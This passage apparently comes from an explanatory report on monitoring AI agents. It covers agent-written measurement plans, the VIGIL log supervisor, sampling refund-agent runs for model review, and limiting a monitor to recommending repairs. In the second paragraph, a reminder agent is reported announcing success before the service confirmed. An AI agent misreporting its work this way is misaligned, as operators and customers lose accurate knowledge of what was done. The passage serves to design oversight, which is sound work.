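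Congdon has an agent write a plan for what to measure, and ordinary code carries it out. If a measurement looks wrong, an agent investigates and can call a person. He reports that this gave much clearer signals and used far fewer tokens than having an agent do all the monitoring itself. An engineer can also read the plan and test it by deliberately introducing faults before relying on it.

Cruz (2025) describes a similar division in *VIGIL*, a supervisor that reads another agent's logs but can't change its code. Fixed rules score each logged event, and a model helps propose repairs. In a demonstration, VIGIL found that a reminder agent was announcing success before the reminder service had sent confirmation, which took an average of 97 seconds. VIGIL's own diagnostic tool then crashed. VIGIL reported the exact error, continued with a simpler diagnosis and suggested a fix, which a person applied.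 This was one trial on an artificial agent with twelve logged events, but it shows that a monitor can report its own fault.

For the refund agent, rules could examine every run and a model could read only some of them. A complete record of a normal run has about 7,000 tokens, so a model that read all 1,000 daily runs would use 7 million tokens a day, or 18% of what the agent reads. If it read only the 62 runs that the state check rejects and 100 others chosen at random, it would use about 1.1 million, or 3%. The random runs could reveal faults that no rule covers, such as an agent that has stopped asking customers to confirm their identity.

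The shop should let the model read records and recommend repairs, but not carry them out. It could also let the model pause payments, since a mistaken pause does little harm and staff can end it. When the model finds a new kind of fault, an engineer should turn the finding into a rule that covers the whole system. Wu once added a missing line of code in one place, and two days later an automatic tool left out the same line in eight others. Wu has recorded no repeat of any fault that a program now checks for across all the code.
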